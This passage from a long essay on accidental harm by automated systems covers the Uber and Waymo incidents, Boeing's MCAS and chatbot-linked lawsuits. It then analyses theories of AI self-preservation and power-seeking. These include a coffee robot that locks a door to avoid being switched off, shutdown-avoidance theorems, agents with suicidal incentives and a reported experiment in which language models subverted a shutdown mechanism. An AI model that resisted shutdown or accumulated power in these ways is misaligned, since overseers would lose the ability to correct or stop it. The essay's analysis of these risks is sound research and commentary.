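| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Each change of label did more harm than the wrong label alone, because the software stopped using the record of where the object had been. A few seconds of positions would have been enough to show that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. Instead, the software predicted her path from each new label. A vehicle or bicycle would normally follow its lane and an unknown object would stay still, so none of these predictions had her crossing the road.

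The system had a category for pedestrians but never put her in it. Doing so might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that one would cross only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian long enough to observe the movement. People could be expected to cross there, since the central reservation had brick paving that looked like a path, next to signs telling people not to cross. At the board's request, the city counted people on foot there one day in June and found 66, though a concert nearby had probably raised the number.

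With 1.5 seconds left, the car planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency but did not respond to it for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because it was worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the system was meant to check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator was meant to take over, but the system did not warn the operator that an emergency had begun. The worry about false alarms was reasonable, since sudden braking can cause the kind of rear-end crash that Brettin, Braun and colleagues simulated, but the delay also held back braking when it was needed.

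After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and she died at the scene.

The board's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each of these choices mattered. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Immediate braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the speed at impact to about 17 miles per hour. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which in theory would have stopped it just short of her. Both calculations ignore the time that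 brakes take to act and a separate limit that Uber had set on how abruptly braking could build up. With that second limit, even immediate braking would have left the car travelling at about 34 miles per hour at impact. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have done little. Slowing gently in the seconds before the emergency would have helped far more.

Other protections were missing. Volvo's own collision-avoidance system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and had been looking down until about a second before the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had put two people in each test car until less than five months earlier. The board found that the company rarely checked how the remaining operators behaved, although it had the means to.

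The board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision, and found shortcomings in Arizona's oversight of testing. The table shows the software making errors for more than four seconds before the operator could have been asked to do anything, but the board was assessing an experimental system whose designers had relied on a person to catch its mistakes. On that view, the accident required both the software's errors and the operator's failure to catch them.

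Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a crash is unavoidable. According to Fortune, the company told the board that the revised version would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. That is Uber's own estimate, made for a crash it already knew about, but the repair is plausible. The software mainly needed to keep track of where she had been, which required no new concept of a person.

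### Waiting at dark traffic lights

Koopman's remedy for the Cruise car, to stay put until a person approves the next move, has a drawback. On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stood still at intersections. Tandon and colleagues include the episode among their cases.

Drivers are supposed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. A few days after the outage, Waymo said that its cars did the same and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. During the outage they sent so many at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood waiting, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and said it would give its cars information about power failures so that they could cross more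 readily.

A check that makes one car safer can thus fail when a whole fleet needs it at the same time. Human drivers also got stuck that evening, but they did not all have to contact the same office. The failure was more one of capacity than of perception, though this account comes from the company itself. The evidence of danger is also weaker than in the Cruise and Uber cases, because the episode shows only obstruction, not injury.

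### A comparison from aviation

The deadliest case of this general kind involved conventional automation, not AI. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner followed fixed control rules and learned nothing from data. It was designed to push the nose down when the aircraft was pitched too steeply against the airflow, which can lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

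MCAS took its reading from a single sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft was not close to a stall, but MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the pilots pulled it back up, until the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. Indonesian investigators named the reliance on one sensor among the causes of the Lion Air crash, along with Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise the problem and respond.

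This closely resembles the Cruise accident. In both cases, the system made a protective manoeuvre that was right for the situation it had registered but disastrous in the actual one. Such accidents don't require the opacity of machine learning, since MCAS was not intelligent and engineers could read every rule in it. The 346 deaths happened because MCAS controlled an airliner's tail and was hard for the crew to overrule.

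### Injuries per mile

None of these cases shows whether automated driving is more dangerous than human driving, because that comparison requires the number of injuries per mile driven. Cruise said that the October 2023 collision was the first in which one of its driverless cars had injured a pedestrian, in more than five million miles, and Quinn Emanuel repeated the figure. A single injury gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate. If such injuries occur independently, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000.

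Waymo has driven much further. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of its driverless cars with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Their paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The interval around the second figure is wide, from 39 to 99 percent, because there were few serious crashes.

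The authors work for Waymo, and peer review does not remove that conflict of interest. Outsiders can check part of the work, though, because American regulators publish the crash reports that companies must file. The human benchmark is harder to get right, because police never hear of many minor crashes and a company's cars may drive in easier places or at easier times than the average driver. The researchers had to correct for both, but even a large error in those corrections would be unlikely to turn a 92 percent reduction into an increase.

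American drivers are involved in roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would average fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death. The result would apply only to the software and roads used for those miles.

A low average injury rate can also hide new causes of injury. If Waymo's figures are right, pedestrians are much safer near its cars than near the average driver, but a few could still suffer injuries that no attentive human would have caused, as the woman in San Francisco did. The rate comparison counts injuries from new kinds of crash, which Roff's estimate of lives saved does not, but it covers only crashes that have already happened.

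A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how much the assessment of a self-driving car depends on which human driver it is compared with. During drop-off near a primary school, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. A car has more than five times as much energy at 14 miles per hour as at 6, so by Waymo's figures the software made the impact much less severe.

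But that estimate is for a human driver in the same spot, at about the same speed, so it compares only how soon each would brake. A careful driver who saw a school, children and double-parked cars might already have been going more slowly. The NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for its surroundings, which Waymo's comparison doesn't cover.

### When the mechanism is unknown

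Many deaths enter the statistics before anyone knows what the software did. At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla struck and killed a 71-year-old man trying to cross a motorway on foot in Vallejo, California. Barmann (2026), in *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*, reported the same day that the 26-year-old driver said the car had been in "Full Self-Driving" mode. Despite the name, this is a driver-assistance system. It steers, changes lanes and controls speed, but Tesla requires the driver to stay in control.

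The known facts support the argument that software can kill by accident much less than the headline suggests. The claim that the mode was on comes from the driver. Police watched the car's video and said that the car was travelling at 70 miles per hour when it hit the man. They said that it braked and steered left to avoid him, but not whether the software or the driver did so. At least one other vehicle then struck him, and its driver did not stay. At that speed a car needs about 70 metres to stop even under hard braking, so even a perfect driver might have hit a man who walked out of the dark. Alternatively, the software might have failed to recognise him for several seconds, as Uber's did with Herzberg. The public account at that point was consistent with either explanation, and the police investigation was still open.

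Chen (2026), in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*, reported the end of a case over a death in Arizona in 2023. According to Barmann, the victim was a 71-year-old woman and her family had brought the suit. Because the case was settled, no court decided what caused the crash, which is one more reason to be careful with the totals in Tuovinen. Many of the robot deaths in that survey also do not belong in a count of AI accidents, because the industrial robots usually ran ordinary programs and surgeons steered the surgical ones.

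### Deaths linked to chatbots

A chatbot can only produce text, so somebody has to act on it before anyone is hurt, which makes the cause much harder to establish than in a collision. Besides the two suicides with a suspected link to a chatbot, Tuovinen lists the case of a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after a chatbot encouraged him. In all three cases, the person had reportedly formed an emotional attachment to the software. Tuovinen calls the findings tentative, and only one person categorized the incidents.

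Two American lawsuits have drawn the most attention. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that the product had drawn him into a harmful dependence. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, finding them legally sufficient if the facts were as she described. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death.

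These are allegations and denials, and none of the steps described here decided whether a chatbot caused a death. Transcripts can show what a chatbot wrote, but not what the same young person would have done without it. If the allegations are true, these cases differ from the road accidents. The Uber software had no way to represent what was about to happen to Herzberg, whereas a chatbot that can discuss suicide at length and still carries on a conversation that makes it more likely would be showing indifference.

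### From these cases to more capable systems

The Cruise and Uber investigations establish that software can injure and kill people even when no part of the system has a hostile aim. It would be hard to explain either log better by assuming such an aim. We can't tell from these investigations how often this will happen with systems that perceive more and can do more.

Greater skill would prevent some of these accidents. A car that kept track of a woman as she tumbled over the Nissan would have made an emergency stop, and one that remembered Herzberg's path would have slowed down. If most accidents came from such lapses, they should become rarer as systems improve, and Waymo's figures are at least compatible with that. But the remaining accidents might be of a different kind. The cars in these cases could take only a few actions, such as braking, steering, stopping or pulling over, all of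 them normal for a car. A system that can choose among thousands of actions has more ways to find one that its designers never thought to forbid, though car crash records can't show how often this would happen.

The size of the harm is also hard to extrapolate. A car's mistake endangers people within a few metres. MCAS, though far simpler than any of the cars here, killed 346 people in two flights because it could steer an airliner. On this evidence, the number of people a mistake can harm depends more on what the machine controls, and on whether anyone can stop it in time, than on how capable it is. By that reasoning, a more capable system is worrying mainly if people respond to its skill by giving it more to control and watching it less, as Uber did when it removed the second operator from the car.

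## Is a system with no wish to survive safe?

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence alone would not make a machine fight to stay alive as an animal does, though some people expect it to. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and point out that intelligence does not supply the goal. Natural selection built the survival instinct into even the simplest organisms because it helped them survive and reproduce. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve that instinct.

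Zador and LeCun think the drive to dominate is also separate from intelligence. People link the two because intelligence helped our often violent primate ancestors gain dominance. Orangutans are also clever, but they live largely alone and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy. If software behaved as though it wanted to survive or rule, the cause would have to be something other than evolution, and a chess program or a route planner contains no obvious cause.

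Zador and LeCun warn of several dangers from AI: weapons, lost jobs, growing inequality, failures in "life-critical applications" and risks that nobody has anticipated. The Cruise and Uber collisions were failures of a life-critical application, so they are consistent with this view. Zador and LeCun reject the idea that machines might take over by accident. Even in the worst case, they write, the robots "will remain under our command". Their argument leaves open whether a system without a survival instinct could still resist people who try to stop it, and hurt them in the process.

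### The coffee argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answers the evolutionary argument with the coffee-fetching robot from the first section, which can't do its job if it is dead. Suppose the robot's program gives a plan 1 point if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Crossing the road at once carries a 5 percent risk of a collision with a truck and leaves a 93 percent chance of coffee. Waiting for a gap in the traffic raises that chance to 98 percent, so the robot waits. It avoids the truck without any fear or idea of death, because it predicts that a wrecked robot delivers no coffee.

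So far the robot's caution is good for everybody, including the truck driver, but it causes trouble when a person could stop the robot. Suppose half of the remaining 2 percent risk of failure is the risk that somebody switches the robot off before it gets back. If locking the door behind it would prevent this, doing so raises the chance of coffee to 99 percent, and the robot locks the door for the same reason that it waited for the truck. Somebody inside may then be unable to get out in a fire. *If Anyone Builds It* says the danger comes from "the work, not from the reason the work is done". The same page extends the argument from survival to resources, since more matter and energy would help with almost any goal.

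The coffee argument applies only if the robot's model includes the off switch, the person who might press it and some action that would prevent this. A chess engine doesn't meet this condition, because its model contains only the board and the pieces, and no legal move affects the plug. It therefore doesn't resist being unplugged, even though it can't deliver checkmate afterwards. Maarten Boudry uses the example of the chess engine against Russell in an essay that readers debate at Human Progress. The example shows that the argument doesn't apply to every program that pursues a goal, but it leaves open what a system would do if it could model and act on the room around it.

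### Small tasks with endless precautions

An AI may use far more resources than its task needs, even if the task is as small as getting one cup of coffee. In a version of the paper-clip story from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI has to make exactly one million clips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it can always raise its expected score a little by counting again or building better instruments. Bostrom called the result *infrastructure profusion*, in which a system turns more and more of its surroundings into equipment for its task and harms people as a side effect.

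Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of advanced AI, took an example from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In his version, the broom's program scores a full cauldron as 1 and an empty one as 0. Even when the cauldron looks full, there is a small chance that it leaks or that the broom has misjudged the level. Adding water makes a full cauldron slightly more likely, so the broom keeps pouring while the workshop floods.

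*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) recounts an older example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky imagined a machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, and which turns the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware to do so. One proof would complete the task, but the task doesn't limit how much hardware the machine may use to find it.

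Some arithmetic shows how such a sequence could run on. Suppose the chance of failure starts at 1 percent and each precaution halves it. After n precautions it is

0.01 ÷ 2ⁿ

The first precaution therefore adds 0.005 to the expected score, the second adds 0.0025 and the tenth about 0.00001. The gains shrink but never reach zero. If the score doesn't penalize precautions or count injuries to bystanders, the plan with one more precaution always scores higher. If each precaution has an independent 1 percent chance of injuring somebody, 20 precautions have an 18 percent chance of doing so, and 100 have a 63 percent chance. In practice, rounding might end the sequence, because a computer that stores the chance of success to about 16 decimal places would record no further improvement after roughly 50 precautions.

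The planner would stop adding precautions much sooner if each one used up something it values. If each precaution uses up time or material worth a ten-thousandth of the full cauldron, the planner takes six and stops, because the seventh would add less value than it uses up. If each uses up a millionth of the cauldron's value, the planner takes 13. The number stays low even when each precaution uses up very little, because the gains from further precautions shrink so fast.

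A penalty for injuries works the same way. If an injury counts as heavily as an empty cauldron, a precaution with a 1 percent chance of injury has an expected penalty of 0.01. This exceeds the 0.005 gained from the first precaution, so the planner takes none. If an injury counts for only a hundredth as much, the planner takes six precautions, with about a 6 percent chance of hurting somebody. The sequence of precautions is therefore endless only if they carry almost no penalty themselves and the planner gives injuries almost no weight or doesn't predict them.

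A designer could also tell the broom to accept any plan with at least a 99.9 percent chance of success. Four precautions are enough for that, but the rule also accepts the plan with 50 precautions and gives the broom no reason to choose the smaller plan.

### Why many goals favour staying switched on

Each of these stories concerns a single goal chosen to make a point. Turner and colleagues asked whether the pattern holds for goals in general. They used a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which a system moves between states and each action determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect as much reward as possible over time.

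Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the central idea with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game ends when a ghost kills the player or when the player eats an apple or a cherry. The scores 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. Death has the highest score in only two of them, so a player that always goes for the highest score avoids the ghost in the other four. The player avoids death in most cases because survival leaves more endings open. With a thousand endings besides death, death would have the highest score in only one case in 1,001.

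The theorem generalises this swap. If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping the rewards for shutdown and some other lasting state gives a function that favours staying on. Under the right symmetries, at least as many of the rearranged functions favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, while an agent that stays on can usually reach several others. Turner and colleagues conclude that policies that maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

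They define *power* as the average ability to achieve goals. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward one step later count γ times as much, the power of a state *s* is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now, V*(s) is the largest total reward that any policy can expect from there, and the average is over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, which is the expected value of the larger of two random numbers. With three such choices the power is 3/4, so having more options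 is valuable on average, even before anyone has chosen a goal for the agent.

The theorem applies only when the number of states is finite, the agent can observe them completely, and its policy is exactly optimal. Its main result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward. As Turner and colleagues acknowledge, most real tasks are only partly observable and learned policies are rarely optimal. In the claim about "most" reward functions, every rearrangement of the rewards has equal weight, although real designers try to choose good ones. The result covers where an agent tends to end up but not how it gets there, and the paper includes an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues also leave open when an agent that gains power would take it away from people.

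The tendency of optimal policies to preserve options can favour safety, but it does not protect anything that a particular objective ignores. In one of the paper's examples, a room contains a vase, and optimal policies tend not to break it straight away because a broken vase leaves fewer options. But this is a statistical tendency across reward functions, and a robot rewarded only for moving a box, like the one in the first section, gains nothing by sparing the vase.

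### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal and required only that its decision process be *retargetable*, which roughly means that rearranging its settings can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Their examples include a process that chooses an ending at random and one that takes a number from one to six and chooses death only if the number is one. Both usually keep Pac-Man alive. The proof therefore applies to far more than ideal planners, but it also means that a process can "tend to seek power" without wanting power or anything else. The random process usually survives because two of the three endings are fruit.

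Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that training with a reward changes a neural network but does not guarantee that the network will pursue that reward in new situations. In the earlier theorem, the reward function represents the agent's goal, which may not be true of a trained system. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading for this kind of question.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bridge this gap. They start from the fact that several goals can explain the same behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, experimenters rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Its behaviour in training had fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end".

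Krakovna and Kramar consider all the goals that fit an agent's training and put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training doesn't constrain the rewards for states the agent never visited, so those rewards can be swapped as in the Pac-Man example. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep returning to, and gives enough weight to the future, at least n out of every n + 1 of these goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90 percent when there are nine such states.

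The theorem depends on demanding assumptions, which the paper states openly. The agent must have learned a goal, and every goal that fits the training must be equally likely. Rewards can't be negative, and the new situation can't lead back to any state from training. The shutdown state must also not have appeared in training. If a company regularly practised shutdown during training, the theorem would therefore not apply to its system, though the practice might not carry over to situations that look very different.

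### An agent that prefers its own end

The ban on negative rewards matters because the sign of the rewards can determine whether an agent avoids its own death or seeks it, as *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) showed. The paper studied AIXI and two related agents. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a general intelligence that considers every computable environment it might be in. No real computer could run it, but researchers can prove theorems about it.

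Such an agent takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, then acts again. Martin and colleagues define its death as the point after which no more observations arrive. The agent's model can include a chance of death without representing death explicitly. Suppose the model gives one possible next observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other one 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is the probability of death. Nothing that happens after death adds to the agent's expected reward, so death has a value of zero.

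Suppose the agent expects ten more steps with a reward of 0.3 each and ignores discounting. Living is worth 3 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. If we subtract 1 from every reward, each step brings −0.7 and living is worth −7, but dying is still worth 0, so it dies. In most theories of decision-making, this subtraction would change nothing because it would lower every option equally. Here it lowers only the options in which the agent is alive. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that, if no reward is negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action certain to kill it at once, provided some other action is worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available.

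This result is the clearest support for the claim that a system needs no idea of death to behave as if its own death mattered. The authors note that the value of zero appears nowhere in the agent's program. The result also shows that self-preservation doesn't come automatically with intelligence, because the same agent, with the same knowledge and skill, can protect or destroy itself depending on where the designers put the zero.

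An agent that seeks its own end isn't necessarily safe to be near. Engineers often subtract a point for every second a robot takes, so that it hurries. Suppose a delivery robot has 300 seconds of its trip left, and a crash would subtract 200 points but stop the per-second deductions. The robot would lose 200 points by crashing at once and 300 by finishing the trip, so it scores better by crashing, even if somebody is standing in the way. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use a preference for death as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk and that a safe way for it to self-destruct would be hard to design.

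They also found that an agent treats its own survival as evidence that its environment is safe, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose the agent starts out equally unsure whether its environment is harmless or has a 10 percent chance of killing it at every step. If it survives 20 steps, it will be only about 11 percent confident that the environment is dangerous. Under certain assumptions, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it follows shrinks towards zero, even when the true risk doesn't. If people share that risk, for example by riding in the same vehicle, the agent's growing confidence endangers them too. But an agent that always avoids a cliff gains no false evidence about the cliff and can go on treating a jump as fatal.

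### Staying alive to avoid surprises

The theorems concern ideal agents. Experiments with real learning software have also produced self-protective behaviour that nobody asked for. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to avoid surprise. Each agent kept a statistical model of the states it had met so far in an episode, and its reward for a new state was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that state:

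r(s) = log p(s)

A state with a probability of one half earns about −0.7, and a state with a probability of one in a hundred earns about −4.6, so an agent scores best by repeatedly returning to familiar states. The reward has no term for winning or surviving.

In Tetris, pieces keep falling whatever the player does, and as the board fills, it forms patterns the agent hasn't seen. The easiest way to keep the board familiar is to clear it. After training, the agent played almost perfectly and didn't lose, matching an agent that was penalized for losing. In scenes based on the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, and others learned to stay on a treadmill or keep their balance while objects flew at them. Agents rewarded for novelty instead jumped off the cliff, because falling produces many new states.

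Berseth and colleagues chose these settings because they are unstable: disruptive things happen even if the agent does nothing. They expected the method to do poorly on most Atari games, where the screen changes little until the player acts, so an agent can avoid surprise by doing nothing. The agents also didn't always find safety without help. In a maze with pursuers, an agent had to go through unfamiliar doors to reach a refuge, and it learned to do this only when it also had a bonus for exploring. For discrete states, the reward is never above zero, so if death ended the rewards permanently, surprise minimisation could push an agent towards death, as in the theorem of Martin and colleagues. The behaviour therefore depends on how designers treat the end of a game.

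The experiments support Russell on one point, since the agents behaved as if they wanted to live, although survival was not their objective. The experiments are weaker evidence about danger to people. Berseth and colleagues list shooting enemies in Doom among the behaviours that emerged, and an agent could plausibly make its world more predictable by removing whatever disturbs it. People are a large source of disturbance in most real places. But the Doom characters were attacking, and the experiments included no harmless bystanders.

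Later use of surprise minimisation has been more modest. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applied it to energy management, where price signals influence how much electricity people use. It added a surprise reward, with a weight of 0.12, to the ordinary energy reward. In simulation, the combined agent produced steadier energy use than one without the extra reward. This system, in which surprise minimisation plays a small part and the main objective comes from the designers, is a better guide to how engineers are likely to use the method than an agent with no other goal.

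### Poorly aimed power

A forum essay, *Poorly-Aimed Death Rays*, makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on self-preservation. In its thought experiment, an engineer in a cavern has to fire a planet-destroying beam through a narrow tunnel at Jupiter. The beam comes from a crystal, and its direction is hard to predict. After many tests at low power, the engineer can predict the direction with 97 percent confidence. At full power, a slight error remains, and the beam grazes the tunnel wall and blows up the Earth.

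The engineer tries thicker shielding, but the beam goes through it. He tries an off switch, but the beam kills him before news of the error reaches him. Firing at low power is safe but doesn't destroy Jupiter. He even performs an exorcism on the crystal, which changes nothing because no demon was aiming the beam. By analogy, the essay treats strong *optimisation*, the power to reshape the world to fit some specification, as dangerous in itself. Removing any will from a superintelligent system would not help if its power still missed the target slightly.

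The exorcism is the best part of the analogy, because removing malice doesn't improve the aim. The crystal is the weak part, because the story stipulates that the slightest error destroys the Earth, so it isn't evidence that a slightly wrong objective would do the same. Most errors in the systems people have built so far have had limited effects, and engineers have often been able to learn from them. The essay concedes that nothing in it proves the analogy valid and that readers might doubt whether a small misalignment would destroy the world. A later section discusses whether mistakes could lead to extinction.

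One reader replied that an AI without volition would be far safer, because people could proceed slowly, build in stopping points and examine its outputs before acting on them. Another answered that any system that optimises something in the world already has "volition" in the sense that matters. A third pointed to worldwide statistics for 1990 to 2019, in which suicide, homicide, war and terrorism together account for only a few percent of deaths each year. Most deaths are therefore caused by things that have no will. This doesn't show that removing the will from a powerful machine would be pointless, since wanting plays no part in how dangerous diseases and accidents are. The first reader's point is more practical, because a system that produces a plan and waits gives people time to find the error, as long as they can understand the plan and the system can't act before they approve it.

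### How far do real systems fit these arguments?

All these arguments are strongest for a system that pursues one objective relentlessly and has many ways to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether AI systems will be like that. He accepts that power would help with a wide range of goals, but argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue it, because agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent that does pursue some power may still stop far short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad thinks both steps need their own arguments, which the leading arguments don't supply.

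The calculations on precautions partly support Thorstad. A penalty for injury equal to the value of the whole task stopped the planner before its first precaution, and even a weak penalty stopped it after six. A system would continue for long only if it drastically undervalued people or failed to foresee that it was harming them. Thorstad focuses on the undervaluing and thinks evidence of such extreme misalignment is lacking. Failure to foresee harm, as in the Cruise collision, is a separate problem that a heavier penalty doesn't solve.

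Thorstad also thinks that training on human language makes the crudest failures less likely. Russell once imagined a superintelligent system that has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours to run its trials sooner. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a language model he calls far from the best, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. By contrast, the well-known cases of software exploiting a badly written objective often involve very simple agents. One, which had to minimise the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head.

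A good answer in conversation shows that a model can recognise a terrible plan, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do with tools and a long task, where it makes many small decisions and none of them looks like giving everyone cancer. The hospital software in the first section forecast deaths accurately and still gave the forecast no weight. According to an abstract quoted at Human Progress, several recent language models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism in experiments to finish a simple task, though their behaviour varied with the wording of their instructions.

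The arguments are also weaker for a system with limited powers. A broom that can only carry water can flood a workshop but can't build a second one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that the idea may be of limited use for predicting behaviour, because in many situations no option clearly offers more power than the others. The prediction is more useful for an agent that has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This suggests that the coffee argument reveals little about the danger from a delivery robot on a pavement, which is better judged by the robot's ordinary collisions. The argument becomes more informative as people give a system access to money, computers and machinery, because the system then has more ways to remove obstacles.

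Some tasks also reward self-destruction. Boudry imagines an intelligent drone with orders to find a target and blow itself up. It would have no reason to survive the mission, and he thinks it would have no survival instinct unless somebody programmed one. A reader objected that the drone must still preserve itself until it reaches the target, or it can't complete the mission. Boudry replied that a drone can follow such a strategy without wanting to live, and would accept being switched off. Both could be right, because the coffee argument concerns what the drone does on the way, not what it wants. Whether it accepts the off switch depends on what its designers built into its objective and controls. In either case, a drone with no wish to survive would still endanger the passengers of a bus if it mistook the bus for its target.

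## How do threat models based on intent differ?

A threat model describes how harm could come about, which helps people decide what to guard against. Many threat models for AI are *intent-based*, meaning they start with a person or an AI system that aims to cause harm or at least knows that harm will follow. Looking for intent is a good way to catch a saboteur, but it works less well for accidents, partly because "nobody intended it" can describe both a system that did not know it would hurt someone and a system that predicted the injury and gave it no weight.

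### Four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues divide the dangers of very capable AI into four areas. In *misuse*, a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses it to attack a water supply. In *misalignment*, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a *mistake*, the system produces a short series of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they will. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid "may not be aware that a transmission line requires maintenance", so it overloads the line and causes a power cut. *Structural risks* arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system would not have prevented the harm.

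Misuse, misalignment and mistakes differ in what somebody wanted or knew. Suppose an AI agent overloads a power line, which burns out and causes a power cut. This is misuse if a saboteur told the agent to overload the line. It is misalignment if the agent had the maintenance record, predicted that the line would burn out and overloaded it anyway. It is a mistake if the record was missing and the agent didn't know the line would burn out. The damage to the line would be the same in each case. The power cut would be a structural risk if every power company had reduced maintenance because its competitors had.

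Shah and colleagues chose these areas because each needs different protections, and they say that the areas overlap and don't cover everything. Their definitions of misuse, misalignment and mistakes all involve harm that the developer did not intend, so none of them covers a developer who wants to cause harm, for example with a weapon that works as intended.

They also use "know" in a very broad sense. In their sense, an AI system knowingly causes harm if the harm has an *intrinsic reason*, a factor in the system or its training that the designers would not endorse. A lending model that rejects more applicants from a minority because part of it responds to their ethnicity has an intrinsic reason for the harm, even if it could never report that reason. An *extrinsic reason* lies in the system's surroundings. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody has told it about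 the funeral, the bad taste is a mistake.

Since training counts as part of what the system "knows", a flawed reward function is an intrinsic reason too. The robot in the first section, rewarded only for moving a box, would therefore seem misaligned when it knocks over the vase, even if nothing in it represents vases. By the same reasoning, a system could "knowingly" kill somebody without any concept of death. Shah and colleagues summarise misalignment as the AI being an adversary, which describes a scheming machine much better than it does this robot.

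### Classifying accidents by how they happen

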